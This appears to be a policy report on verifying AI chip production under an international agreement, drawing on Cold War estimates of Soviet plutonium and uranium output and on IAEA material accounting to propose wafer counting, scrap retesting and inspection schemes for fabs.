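A reactor that makes plutonium also makes krypton-85, a radioactive gas with a half-life of 10.7 years. The gas stays in the fuel until a reprocessing plant opens it. Krypton hardly reacts with anything, so most of it escapes and mixes through the atmosphere. The amount released is roughly proportional to the plutonium separated.

Von Hippel, Albright and Levi (1986), in *Quantities of Fissile Materials in US and Soviet Nuclear Weapons Arsenals*, used public measurements of the gas to limit how much plutonium the Soviet Union could have. Their method works as follows:

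1. Measure krypton-85 at sea level at many latitudes and calculate a global average.
2. Multiply by the size of the atmosphere to get the total amount in the air.
3. Add back what has decayed, which gives everything ever released.
4. Subtract the releases from nuclear tests and from reprocessing plants outside the communist states.
5. Convert the remainder into plutonium.

By the start of 1984, about 145 million curies (a unit of radioactivity) of krypton had entered the atmosphere. Known sources accounted for about 86 million, which left 59 million, plus or minus 10 million, for the communist states. Von Hippel and colleagues' conversion factors for weapons reactors give 2.3 tonnes of plutonium per million curies, so the remainder equals about 136 tonnes, plus or minus 24. This is an upper limit on Soviet weapons plutonium, because some of the krypton could have come from China or from Soviet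 submarine and power-station fuel.

Most of the uncertainty came from estimates of releases from the West's own plants. Von Hippel and colleagues allowed for a 10 percent error in these known releases, or about 9 million curies, compared with an error of 5 million in the total. For mid-1958, subtracting the known releases from the total left zero, plus or minus about 3 million curies, although Soviet reactors had been running for ten years. Estimating a fab's AI chip production by subtracting phone chips from its output has the same weakness.

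The method was also slow to reveal changes in production. From 1981 to 1984 the remainder grew by 2.7 ± 1.7 million curies a year, equivalent to about 6 ± 4 tonnes of plutonium. If the Soviet Union had halved production in those years, the krypton data would not have clearly shown it.

Errors in the air measurements would also affect the plutonium limit. *Krypton-85 in the atmosphere* (Korsakov and Tertyshnik, 2013) reports readings over European Russia for 1971 to 1995 that were 15 percent lower than those over Western Europe. If the global total for 1984 had been 15 percent too high, correcting it would have lowered the limit from 136 tonnes to 86.

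### Reading the Urals power grid from a photograph

Analysts tried to estimate Soviet enriched uranium production from electricity use, because a diffusion plant's output is proportional to the power it uses as long as its efficiency stays the same. The first Soviet enrichment plant was at Verkh-Neyvinsk (now Novouralsk) in the Urals, and the Soviet government classified the region's power data.

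*The Decryption of a Picture* (Lowenhaupt, 1967) describes how the CIA worked out the plant's power supply. In August 1958 Lowenhaupt's colleague Charles Reeves, who had once controlled the flow of power around Boston, found a photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok*. It showed a control room in Sverdlovsk with a wall diagram of the region's power stations, transmission lines and substations. A censor had covered the names and meters with tape, and the magazine had cropped the edges.

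Reeves and Lowenhaupt first listed what the diagram might show. The dots might be switches, transformers or generators, and the lines might include small local ones as well as the main 110- and 220-kilovolt network. With this list, they could look for evidence that would rule out some of the possibilities.

Reeves made his breakthrough when he recognised the Kama hydroelectric station from the layout of its lines, which a Soviet trade journal had printed. Soviet publications also reported that two 220-kilovolt lines ran from Kama to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, where they met a line from the east. He followed these lines across the photograph and identified four more stations and substations. A British delegation that visited two of the region's power stations in 1957 had found five generators at one and eight at the other, which matched the number of dots at those locations on the diagram.

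The lines to the enrichment plant were harder to trace because they ran off the top of the picture. A book celebrating 40 years of electricity in the Urals gave the length of a line from the Nizhnyaya Tura power station "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railway and reached Verkh-Neyvinsk instead. He inferred a substation there from another copy of the photograph, cropped slightly higher. Balloon photographs of the Urals showed the strips cut through the forest for power lines, which confirmed several routes.

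Reeves concluded that seven 110-kilovolt lines and three 220-kilovolt lines supplied the plant. In April 1959 he calculated that it received 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15 percent. By then he had used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, four reports of delegation visits and about 25 local photographs. Photographs taken by a U-2 spy plane that July showed that his estimate was only about 10 percent too high.

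This check was not fully independent, because the U-2 also photographed power lines and substations, and no one had readings from Soviet meters. Lowenhaupt was also describing his own team's success. But the result was much better than CIA managers had expected. It was also better than the agency's economic analysts could easily have achieved with the method they were trying, which was to estimate the region's total power and subtract ordinary use. A 1961 CIA report put the capacity available in the Urals at about 6,500 megawatts, so a 5 percent error in that total would be 325 megawatts, about a third of the plant's supply.

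### Why the power supply did not reveal the uranium output

To estimate how much enriched uranium a plant produced from its electricity use, analysts also needed to know its efficiency. *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* (Bukharin 2004) draws on declassified National Intelligence Estimates, the joint assessments of the US intelligence agencies. In 1954 the agencies called the lack of evidence on enrichment capacity "one of the most serious gaps" in their knowledge. By 1965 they had reasonably accurate figures for the power going into the diffusion plants, but were still very unsure how efficiently the plants used it.

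*History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (Podvig 2011) estimates that Novouralsk could perform about 0.9 million separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment) a year at the end of 1957. If the plant drew 910 megawatts, which is Reeves's figure corrected for the 10 percent error, it would have used about 8,900 kilowatt-hours per unit. American diffusion plants needed roughly 2,500. An analyst who knew the plant's power supply almost exactly but assumed American efficiency would therefore have overestimated its output by a factor of about 3.5. The true factor may be smaller, because some of the power may have gone to other uses and Podvig's capacity figure is a reconstruction.

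Efficiency also changed over time. Podvig reports that upgrades between 1958 and 1962 doubled the plant's capacity. The Soviet Union then replaced diffusion with gas centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning the gas and need a small fraction of the electricity. By 1979 Novouralsk had more than ten times its 1957 capacity. An analyst who judged production by electricity use alone might have thought it was falling.

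US intelligence missed the start of the Soviet shift to centrifuges. In July 1964 it judged significant centrifuge production unlikely, partly because the diffusion plants were so large, but a pilot centrifuge plant had been running at Novouralsk since 1957. Bukharin says the first industrial centrifuge plant was completed in 1964, while Podvig says it opened in three phases between 1964 and 1966. The pilot plant was tiny, so the mistake hardly affected estimates of past output. It mattered more later, because Podvig estimates that centrifuges did about 70 percent of all Soviet enrichment up to 1988.

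The West already knew about centrifuge technology. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on the Soviet centrifuge project, returned home and patented a design. According to a Soviet centrifuge designer whom Bukharin quotes, Soviet officials chose not to object because objecting would have revealed that they were using centrifuges.

Other scientists who returned from the Soviet Union were similarly limited as sources. German and Austrian specialists provided much of the West's early information about sites, people and lines of research. But Soviet officials had kept them away from work directly related to weapons and made them wait two years before going home, so their knowledge was incomplete and out of date. Returnees were most useful for finding plants. Gresham, writing for the website Warfare History Network, says that immigrants told the CIA about huge construction projects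 near Tomsk, and that contamination on one man's fur hat confirmed the site was nuclear.

Uranium ore supplies put another upper limit on Soviet production, but only a rough one. On Podvig's assumptions, one tonne of weapon-grade uranium took about 224 tonnes of feed. The amount depends on how much uranium-235 the plant left in its waste, which outsiders did not know. Leaving 0.30 percent instead of 0.25 percent would raise the feed needed by about 14 percent. Podvig also assumes that the feed had already been through the plutonium reactors, so the same ore could supply both plutonium and enriched uranium production, and an analyst who divided the ore between them would have set the limit too low.

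### The estimates and the later figures

Russia has never published how much fissile material it made for weapons, so the later figures are estimates too. *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (Diakov 2011) estimates that production of weapon-grade plutonium totalled 145 tonnes, plus or minus 8. Diakov used historical documents and memoirs to reconstruct each reactor's power and operating time. About 15 tonnes were made after September 1994, and his annual rates imply that roughly 38 more were made between the start of 1984 and September 1994. That leaves about 90 tonnes made before 1984 to compare with the krypton limit.

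| Quantity | Estimate at the time | Later figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply to Verkh-Neyvinsk (CIA, 1959) | 1,000 MW ± 15% | About 910 MW, from U-2 photographs | 10% too high |
| Power use of the plutonium reactor at Kyshtym (CIA, 1959) | 150 MW ± 30% | None, because clouds hid the site from the U-2 | Unknown |
| Enrichment by centrifuge (US intelligence, 1964) | Significant production unlikely | Industrial plant opened in 1964–66 | Missed the change |
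| Soviet plutonium by 1984 (krypton data of von Hippel and colleagues) | At most 136 tonnes ± 24 | About 90 tonnes, from Diakov | Limit about 50% above the later figure |
| Soviet highly enriched uranium (von Hippel and colleagues) | Could not estimate it | 1,250 tonnes ± 120, from Podvig | No estimate to test |

Soviet plutonium production was below the estimated upper limit, but the gap of about 50 percent is larger than the estimate's stated margin of error. Some of the extra krypton probably came from naval fuel and from Soviet reactors that made tritium, another weapons material.

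Later sources don't provide a second measurement of the plutonium. NTI's *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management Use and Disposition* (2024) uses 128 tonnes, which is Diakov's 145 minus the 17 he thinks went into nuclear tests, waste and sunken submarines. The uranium figure is even less certain. Podvig's margin of error is 120 tonnes, enough for 6,000 warheads at 20 kilograms each, even though he had Russian histories of the plants to work from.

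Plutonium was easier to estimate than enriched uranium because krypton emissions reflect how much fuel the plants reprocessed. Counting reactors would have been much less reliable. By Diakov's figures, the 12 Soviet plutonium reactors had a combined design power of 10,500 megawatts, but engineers eventually raised it to 18,600. They raised the first reactor from 100 megawatts to 900. An estimate based on design power would have been 44 percent below the reactors' final power. Enrichment plants had no comparable emission to measure, so analysts had to rely on inputs such as electricity and ore.

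### Applying the record to chip fabs

A chip fab resembles an enrichment plant more than a reprocessing plant because it emits no gas in proportion to the number of accelerators it makes. Fabs do release some of the fluorinated gases they use for etching and cleaning, but treatment equipment destroys much of this, and plants making phone chips, memory and flat screens release the same gases. Photoresist use is a better guide, but outsiders need a supplier's records to measure it, whereas krypton from Soviet reprocessing drifted across the border, where they could detect it.

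Electricity use is even less informative for fabs than it was for enrichment. If a 7nm-class wafer takes 1,500 kilowatt-hours (a round number for illustration), the 3,500 wafers a month that could supply the logic for all of Huawei's Ascend 950s in 2026 would use about 7 megawatts. Reeves's margin of error for a single plant was 150 megawatts. Verkh-Neyvinsk also made essentially one product, whereas a fab could switch those wafers from phone chips to accelerators with almost no change in its power use.

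In other respects chip production is much easier to observe. The Soviet Union put its most important nuclear plants in ten closed cities that appeared on no public map. Bukharin quotes a former head of plutonium purification who didn't know how much plutonium was in the boxes he sent out. SMIC and CXMT, by contrast, publish accounts, and foreign engineers still service machines inside Chinese fabs. If Soviet enrichment plants had used foreign suppliers, those suppliers would have had a good chance of noticing if a plant replaced all its machines.

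Even the Soviet Union revealed useful information when it wanted publicity. In *Somewhere in Siberia*, Lowenhaupt recalls that Soviet delegates at a 1958 conference in Geneva announced a new atomic power station in Siberia, which became the key to understanding Soviet plutonium production. The station was probably the Tomsk-7 reactor that Diakov describes as the first in the Soviet Union to produce both plutonium and electricity. Chinese companies announce far more, although SMIC and CXMT disclose almost nothing about advanced logic and HBM.

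Outsiders can also buy Chinese accelerators and take them apart. The nearest Cold War equivalent was collecting radioactive debris from Soviet bomb tests, which revealed the design of a weapon but not how many the Soviet Union had. Less debris was available after the 1963 test ban treaty moved testing underground. Two years later, US intelligence said its estimates of Soviet weapon technology were still based almost entirely on tests up to 1962. Outsiders could similarly lose access to Huawei's best chips if the company stopped selling them and kept them in its own data centres.

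The biggest difference is that analysts have less time to estimate China's computing power than they had to estimate Soviet fissile material. Reeves needed eight months to establish the power supply of one plant, and US intelligence still could not measure the diffusion plants' efficiency 16 years after the first one opened. Those delays mattered less because the Soviet stockpile grew slowly. Diakov estimates that Soviet plutonium production stayed at about 4.5 tonnes a year from 1966 to 1990. By the end of that period, one year's output was less than 4 percent of the total, so misjudging a single year hardly changed the overall estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce more computing power in 2026 than in 2024 and 2025 combined, so an error about 2026 would affect the estimate for most of the stock.

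Chip technology also changes faster than enrichment technology did. The Soviet switch from diffusion to centrifuges took almost 30 years. Between 2025 and 2026, Huawei changed the size of its Ascend dies, their manufacturing process and, in half of its planned output, apparently the type of memory. Analysts now have more sources than the CIA had in 1958, but such changes make their conversion factors outdated within a year or two.

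Von Hippel and colleagues' estimate of American stocks shows how much official records can help. The US government had published how much enrichment its plants did each year and how much uranium-235 they left in their waste. From these figures, von Hippel and colleagues calculated that US enrichment up to 1964 was equivalent to 745 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium, with a margin of error of only 3 percent. The closest equivalents for a fab would be wafer starts and yield.

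## Material accounting inside a declared fab

Under an agreement, a country would declare its fabs and let inspectors in. The inspectors could see the plant's figures for wafer starts and yields, which outsiders have to estimate, but they would still have to verify them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes fab inspections to confirm that a plant makes no more than an agreed number of chips, or only authorised designs. Nuclear inspectors do a similar job through material accounting, which compares the material recorded in a plant's books with the material actually there.

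### How nuclear accounting works

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) divides nuclear plants into material balance areas. The operator must be able to measure everything that enters or leaves an area and take stock of what is inside. After each stocktaking, usually once a year, the operator calculates:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If an area starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, it should hold 550 kg. If the operator measures only 545 kg, 5 kg is unaccounted for.

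The meaning of a gap in the accounts depends on the form of the material. Fuel rods can be counted one by one, so any gap points to a mistake or a theft. Powders and solutions have to be weighed and sampled, and every measurement has some error, so the accounts rarely balance exactly. The IAEA expects an error of 0.2 percent at a uranium enrichment plant, 1 percent at a plutonium reprocessing plant and 25 percent in a separate waste store. Measurement error can also make a plant seem to have gained material. Britain's two nuclear operators reported apparent gains in six of the ten years to 1992, according to Hansard (1994), the record of the British Parliament.

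Inspectors therefore need to decide how large a gap matters. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for manufacturing losses. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

They also need to detect a diversion before the state can use the material. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium metal into weapon parts takes seven to ten days, compared with one to three months for plutonium still in used fuel and three to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. It usually aims to detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for used fuel and one year for low-enriched uranium.

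Between visits, inspectors rely on containment and surveillance. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movements, so inspectors don't have to measure the same material again. A broken seal does not prove that anything is missing, but inspectors then have to go back and measure the material.

### Plutonium unaccounted for at Tokai

Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, describes a plant in Tokai, Japan, that made reactor fuel from plutonium. Soon after it opened in 1988, its operators noticed plutonium powder sticking to the equipment. By 1994 about 69 kg was unaccounted for, more than eight significant quantities.

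The operator had an instrument for measuring the powder inside the sealed work boxes, but its error was about 15 percent, or about 10 kg on 69 kg. Even if the instrument had found all 69 kg, the IAEA could not have ruled out the loss of a significant quantity. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the boxes open, but the operator refused until a campaign group made the dispute public. The operator then closed the plant, recovered the powder and replaced equipment, which cost $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that the gap was below 10 kg. Most of the missing plutonium had evidently been in the equipment, but the remaining gap could still have exceeded a significant quantity.

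Large plants have this problem even when nothing sticks. The IAEA once calculated the smallest loss that accounting could be expected to detect as

E = 3.29 × δ × A

where δ is the relative measurement error and A is the amount of material that passes through between stocktakings. The factor of 3.29 comes from the same error rates as the earlier rule for production caps. For the large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan, an error of 1 percent and yearly stocktaking give 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities.

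Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives a more favourable account, finding no known major failures in the strongest version of the IAEA's system, which also looks for undeclared sites. Both accounts can be right, because Lyman doesn't report that anyone took plutonium from Tokai, only that for years the accounting could not rule it out.

### Balance areas for chip production

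Wafers are easier to account for than plutonium powder because they can be counted individually. Each one carries an identity mark, and the fab's computers track it from machine to machine. Suppose a fab begins the month with 60,000 wafers on the line, starts 10,000 more, finishes 9,800 and breaks 200. It should still have 60,000. If inspectors find only 59,900, the fab has to explain the shortfall, which can't be due to measurement error. The missing 100 wafers could supply the logic for about 2,500 Ascend 950s, at the middle defect density used earlier.

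An accelerator's parts would pass through at least four balance areas:

| Balance area | What enters | What leaves | Records to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic fab | Blank wafers | Finished, broken and test wafers | Wafer purchases, identity marks, masks used, scanner logs |
| Logic test and sawing | Finished wafers | Good dies, rejected dies | Map of results for each wafer, test program versions, scrap weights |
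| HBM stacking | DRAM wafers, base dies | Good stacks, rejected dies and stacks | DRAM test maps, bonder logs, stack test results |
| Packaging | Logic dies, memory, interposers | Accelerators, rejected packages | Parts lists, bonder logs, final test results, serial numbers |

The units counted change during production. Eight DRAM dies and a base die become one stack, and two logic dies and four stacks become one Ascend 950DT. Inspectors can use these ratios to check one area's records against the next area's. They can also compare one area's recorded shipments with the next area's recorded receipts. These two figures should be identical for dies and stacks, unlike at nuclear plants, where measurement error makes them differ.

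A plant could have a large stock of dies, called a die bank, so stores need their own accounts. A state might move dies from one store to another so that inspectors count them twice, a trick that the IAEA lists for nuclear material. Inspectors could prevent this by checking both stores on the same day or by recording the identity of every wafer or die.

A balance area can also keep inspectors out of a sensitive process. IAEA rules let a state ask for a special area around a step that involves commercial secrets. Inspectors could then count wafers into and out of a production line without seeing how the machines inside it work. (Protecting trade secrets is a subject of its own.)

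A fab could still cheat on wafers in several ways. It could record finished wafers as broken, and 800 of these a year would be enough for 20,000 Ascend 950s. Inspectors should therefore insist on seeing the pieces, including the identity marks. The fab could also print real chips on wafers it had declared as machine tests. Or it could run extra wafers it never recorded, since many suppliers sell blank wafers.

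Inspectors can use scanner logs to check for extra wafers, because the total number of exposures should equal the number of wafers times the passes each one needs. But fabs strip and reprint a wafer when a pattern comes out badly, which adds exposures. If reprinting normally varied by 2 percent of exposures, a fab with 120,000 wafer starts a year could hide 2,400 wafers, enough for 60,000 Ascend 950s. Cameras where blank wafers enter the line would do more to prevent this than the logs.

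### Good dies declared as scrap

Once a fab tests its wafers, counting dies is no longer enough to catch false records. The test sorts the 143 dies on an Ascend 950 wafer into good and bad, and the two counts still add up to 143 if the fab reports a good die as bad.

Nuclear plants have a similar weakness. The IAEA warns that a state can use unverified waste and losses to adjust its accounts and hide a diversion. Lyman reports that Japan at first admitted a difference of 206 kg between the plutonium it believed Tokai's reprocessing plant had received and the amount measured there. Months later it reduced the figure to 59 kg, mainly by attributing 106 kg to liquid waste. Lyman doubted that anyone could know the amount of plutonium in the waste that precisely. Chipmaking scraps a far larger share of its product, since about two-thirds of the large dies on an advanced Chinese wafer may fail.

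A fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month and loses none on the line makes 17.16 million dies a year. If its true yield is 35 percent but it declares 33 percent, it hides 2 percent of those dies, or about 343,000 good ones. That is enough for about 170,000 two-die accelerators, before packaging losses. If the accelerators were Ascend 950s, they would equal about 86,000 H100s.

Inspectors could not find this cheat by judging whether the declared yield looked reasonable, because yields change from month to month as engineers adjust the process. If inspectors could predict the true yield with a standard deviation of two percentage points, they could reliably detect only a gap of at least 3.29 times that, or about 6.6 points. A gap of that size would let the plant hide 1.1 million dies, enough for more than 560,000 accelerators.

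Testing the scrap works much better. The plant declares 67 percent of its dies as scrap, and two of those 67 points are good dies. About 3 percent of the scrap therefore works. If a share f of the scrap is good, the probability that a random sample of n dies contains at least one good die is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 3 percent and n at 100, the probability is about 95 percent. The IAEA's own sampling formula gives almost the same answer:

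n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, D is the number of false ones and β is the accepted chance of missing them all. With 11.5 million scrapped dies, 343,000 of them good, and β at 5 percent, the formula gives a sample of 101 dies. The sample can be this small because its size depends on the share of good dies in the scrap, not on the number of scrapped dies. As a rule of thumb, inspectors need to sample about 3/f dies, where f is that share.

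Inspectors can detect larger lies with even smaller samples. In the earlier DRAM example, CXMT declared a 35 percent yield when 50 percent of its dies worked. About 23 percent of the scrap would then be good, and a sample of 12 scrapped dies would be enough. If a packaging line declared a 70 percent yield when its true yield was 85 percent, half of its rejects would work, and inspectors would need to sample only five.

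### How a plant could defeat the retest

The calculation assumes that inspectors draw at random from all the scrap before anyone can remove anything, that the retest detects every working die, and that an honest plant never throws away a good one. The last assumption is the weakest because test machines sometimes fail good dies, for example when a contact is dirty. If 1 percent of an honest plant's scrap worked, a sample of 100 would contain at least one good die 63 percent of the time, and inspectors would often wrongly accuse the plant.

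A larger sample deals with this. If inspectors retest 300 rejected dies and raise the alarm only when seven or more work, an honest plant sets it off about 3 percent of the time, while the plant that hides two points of yield still sets it off about 95 percent of the time. But inspectors first have to establish how often an honest plant's rejected dies work when retested, perhaps by watching the plant test some wafers twice.

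A dishonest plant would try to control what the inspectors sample. It could replace the good dies beforehand with dead ones, since every wafer supplies about 93 dead dies. Inspectors can make a swap much harder by choosing the sample immediately after the plant's own test, while the dies are still part of a whole wafer. The plant could also concentrate its false rejects on a few wafers. It could hide 343,000 good dies by rejecting every die on about 6,900 wafers, less than 6 percent of the year's output. Inspectors who retested every reject on one randomly chosen wafer a month would test more than 1,000 dies a year and still have nearly an even chance of finding no false rejects, so they should spread the sample over many wafers.

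A plant could tamper more subtly by changing the test program to require each die to run slightly faster than the product needs, so that sound dies failed. Repeating the test would give the same result. Inspectors can fix the pass limits in advance, check that the program has not changed and slip in some dies that they know work. They would need the designer's help to write a full test of their own, because only the designer knows what every circuit should do. Nuclear inspectors have faced similar problems. Lyman criticises the IAEA for sharing a laboratory with the operator at Rokkasho, because this created an opportunity for tampering.

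A die with too many faulty cores to sell as an Ascend 950 may still do most of the arithmetic that a sellable one can, and a state that wanted secret compute might use it. The agreement should therefore define a good die by how much it can compute, and the retest should measure that.

The hardest trick to catch would be a circuit, added by the designer, that made a working die look dead until someone entered a secret code. The die would fail every electrical test, including the inspectors' own. Finding the circuit would take a detailed study of the design, but destroying the scrap keeps anyone from unlocking the dies later.

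### Destroying the scrap

Inspectors should hold rejected dies under seal until they have drawn their sample, then watch the plant crush the rest. Crushing the dies too early would destroy the evidence. The IAEA's near-real-time systems are a model for this. They match an operator's declarations with data from the inspectors' own equipment, and the operator takes a step that is hard to reverse, such as welding a container of used fuel shut, only when the two agree.

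Inspectors can quickly check that all the scrap is there by weighing it. At the standard wafer thickness, a 400 mm² die weighs about 0.7 grams, so the example plant's monthly scrap of 958,000 dies should weigh about 690 kg. If someone had removed the 28,600 good dies, the scrap would be about 21 kg too light. The plant could make up the weight with plain silicon, so inspectors also need to examine some of the dies.

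Relying on searches at the gate would be much riskier. The 40,000 dies needed for 20,000 Ascend 950s weigh about 29 kg and would take up about 12 litres if stacked tightly, so one person could carry them out over a year, a pocketful at a time.

### How many accelerators are a significant quantity

A nuclear significant quantity is based on what a state needs for one weapon. For accelerators, the equivalent is the amount of compute that would let a state break the agreement. If the agreement bans training runs above a certain size, it can be calculated as

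significant quantity = C / (r × t)

where C is the number of operations in the smallest banned run, r is the number of operations each H100-equivalent completes per second and t is how long the state could train in secret. Scher and colleagues' figure of two years for 16 H100s to complete 10^24 operations implies an r of about 10^15. If a state could train in secret for four months, the significant quantity would be about 10,000 H100-equivalents for a limit of 10^26 operations and 100,000 for a limit of 10^27.

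The table shows what each amount would mean for the 10,000-wafer fab. The sample sizes assume that an honest plant never scraps a good die.

| | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950s | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Logic dies | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| Change in declared yield that hides them over a year | 0.23 points | 2.3 points |
| Scrapped dies to retest in a year, for 95% detection | About 840 | About 86 |

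Detecting the larger quantity looks achievable. Detecting the smaller one is much harder, because diverted dies would make up only about 0.36 percent of the scrap, and good dies rejected by mistake might make up more than that at an honest plant. If those mistakes made up 1 percent of an honest plant's scrap, inspectors would have to retest about 10,000 dies a year to see the difference. They would also need a very accurate estimate of that rate, because an estimate a third of a percentage point too high would make them miss the whole diversion, and one that much too low would make them suspect an honest plant. Retesting more dies would not correct a wrong estimate, because the error does not shrink as the sample grows.

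Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets a much lower limit of 10^24 operations. By the same formula, its significant quantity would be about 100 H100-equivalents, and eight wafers would supply enough dies for that. Finding that many good dies in a year's scrap would take a sample of more than 80,000 dies, even if the plant never rejected a good die by mistake. Scrap sampling can't verify a limit that low, so a treaty that adopted that limit would have to rely on destroying scrap and watching the finished chips.

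The state also doesn't have to put all the diverted chips in one place. Scher and Thiergart expect that sites with about 5,000 chips each could train a model together, so four such sites could hold the 20,000 Ascend 950s that make up 10,000 H100-equivalents. A state with several fabs could also divert a little less than the limit from each one every year. The limit should therefore apply to the running total for the whole country.

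### How fast detection must be

The closer a diverted part is to a working accelerator, the faster inspectors need to act. A finished accelerator could be running within days or weeks. Loose dies still need memory and packaging, which might take several weeks, and a wafer halfway through the fab needs months. These rough times suggest checking finished accelerators, good dies and scrap every month, and wafers on the line every quarter.

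Monthly sampling can also detect both sudden and gradual diversion. If the fab took all 40,000 dies in one month, about 4 percent of that month's scrap would be good, and retesting about 70 dies would have a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion. If the fab spread the diversion over a year, retesting 70 dies a month would give the same chance of detection by the end of the year, but the state might already have been using some of the chips by then. To reach 95 percent within the first three months, inspectors would need to retest four times as many dies each month.

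A leak at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant at Sellafield, shows how slowly people can react to a discrepancy. A broken pipe spilled solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, nearly 24 significant quantities, into a sealed cell. Lyman reports that the loss went unnoticed for eight months, although the leak was next to a tank used for accounting. The plant's safeguards staff noticed an unusual discrepancy in March 2005. A camera inspection found the spill on 20 April, according to the US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005).

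Huawei's chips take about eight months to go from wafer start to finished package. The Tokai dispute lasted longer, continuing for more than two years after it became public. An agreement on chips would need a rule for what happens during a dispute between inspectors and the plant. For example, the plant might have to hold back all shipments of dies until it had explained a failed retest.

### Forged records and chip identifiers

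Inspectors can sample at random only if the records list everything that exists. A state that controls the whole plant could keep two sets of books from the beginning, and software could make the false set consistent in every detail.

Physical spot checks make it harder to falsify a fab's records. An inspector can pick a carrier of wafers on the line and ask for its history, which can uncover wafers missing from the books. The inspector can also pick a history from the database and ask to see the wafers, which can uncover entries for wafers that don't exist. Inspectors can also compare the books with records held outside the plant, such as toolmakers' service logs and suppliers' records of photoresist deliveries. The true yield is hard to keep secret inside a fab because many engineers need it for their work. Interviews and whistleblower programmes, which Scher and Thiergart recommend for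 checking claims about chip production, could therefore be especially useful.

Cryptography can stop a plant from secretly rewriting its records later. Each night, the fab could compute a hash of the day's data, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single entry, and send only that number to the inspectors. Months later, the inspectors could request the records for a day of their choice and compute the hash again. If the numbers matched, the records would be the original ones, and the fab would have revealed only one day's data. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* describes a broader scheme for exposing counterfeits and tampering, which uses hashes, digital signatures and independent audits to link design files, manufacturing data and the finished chip. The scheme can show that nobody has changed an entry that lists a die as failed, but not that the entry was true when the fab recorded it.

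Identifiers on the chips could expose such a lie later. During testing, the plant can burn a serial number into each die and record the result against it. If a die declared as scrap later turned up working in a data centre, its number would prove the diversion. Because a plant could leave the number blank or give two dies the same one, inspectors could also record tiny electrical differences between dies, which are very hard to copy. Neither method works if the diverted chips go to a site that inspectors never find.

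Published research offers parts of such a system, but not a complete one. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys techniques for checking that chips have not been compromised during design or manufacture, and concludes that no single technique protects well enough. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the most critical chips, and verification by neutral third parties. The paper is mainly about the integrity of chips. A diverted accelerator may be genuine, so these techniques would help to identify chips and protect records but would not replace counting and retesting.

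In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) assessed 24 IAEA tools for use with AI. One is the itemised stock list that nuclear accounting depends on. She proposes an equivalent list for data centres, covering chips, memory and other hardware, but rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand it. A stock list for fabs would face the same obstacle.

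Mechanisms built into the chips are further from use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites estimates that its four highest-priority mechanisms need 1.5 to 4 years of research and development, and says that meters that record a chip's computing have yet to progress from concepts to working prototypes. It also projects that new fabs in restricted countries and advances in distributed training will erode the leverage from concentrated chip manufacturing by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one.

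Counting wafers, sealing scrap and retesting dies require the plant's cooperation but no new chip technology. The designers of the safeguards at Rokkasho called full cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator the most important reason for the safeguards' success. Lyman infers that even a sophisticated system would probably fail if the parties were hostile to each other. A fab has many legitimate reasons to delay an inspector, such as keeping dust out of the cleanroom or protecting a customer's design. The agreement would have to set time limits for access and treat a missed deadline as a failed inspection. Otherwise, the plant could use each delay to replace the scrap.

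## Finding undeclared fabs and hidden stocks

Material accounting can show whether a declared fab's output matches its records, but not whether the country declared all its fabs. The IAEA calls a declaration correct if everything in it is true, and complete if nothing is missing. A country with ten fabs could declare nine, keep accurate records at all nine and pass every inspection, while secretly making accelerators at the tenth.

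### Iraq, North Korea and the Additional Protocol

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and found nothing seriously wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq was enriching uranium in undeclared buildings, some of them at Tuwaitha, a site the inspectors visited. It used calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that Western analysts weren't looking for because the United States had abandoned them decades earlier. Inspectors found the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to accept inspections anywhere. A defector described the work, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a site. Looking only for EUV machines in China would repeat the analysts' mistake, because SMIC makes AI accelerators with older lithography machines.

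In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Some plutonium decays into americium, so the ratio between them shows when someone last purified the material. The IAEA's samples indicated several operations over about three years. US satellite photographs also showed two places that seemed to hold undeclared waste. When the IAEA asked to inspect them in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors knew the declaration was false, but they didn't know how much plutonium was missing.

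The IAEA responded to these failures with the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it declare much more, including uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, usually 24 hours, and take environmental samples. Chip inspectors could copy the wider declarations and short-notice visits, but sampling would help them less. A trace of highly enriched uranium is strong evidence of enrichment, but dust from a 7nm-class line would probably contain much the same materials as dust from a 28nm one.

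### Chinese fabs that are hard to classify

In October 2024 Patel and colleagues described a network of companies that they believe Huawei controls, covering chip plants, machines, materials and optics. They estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking machines that year, up from almost nothing two years earlier, which would make it the fourth-largest buyer in the world.

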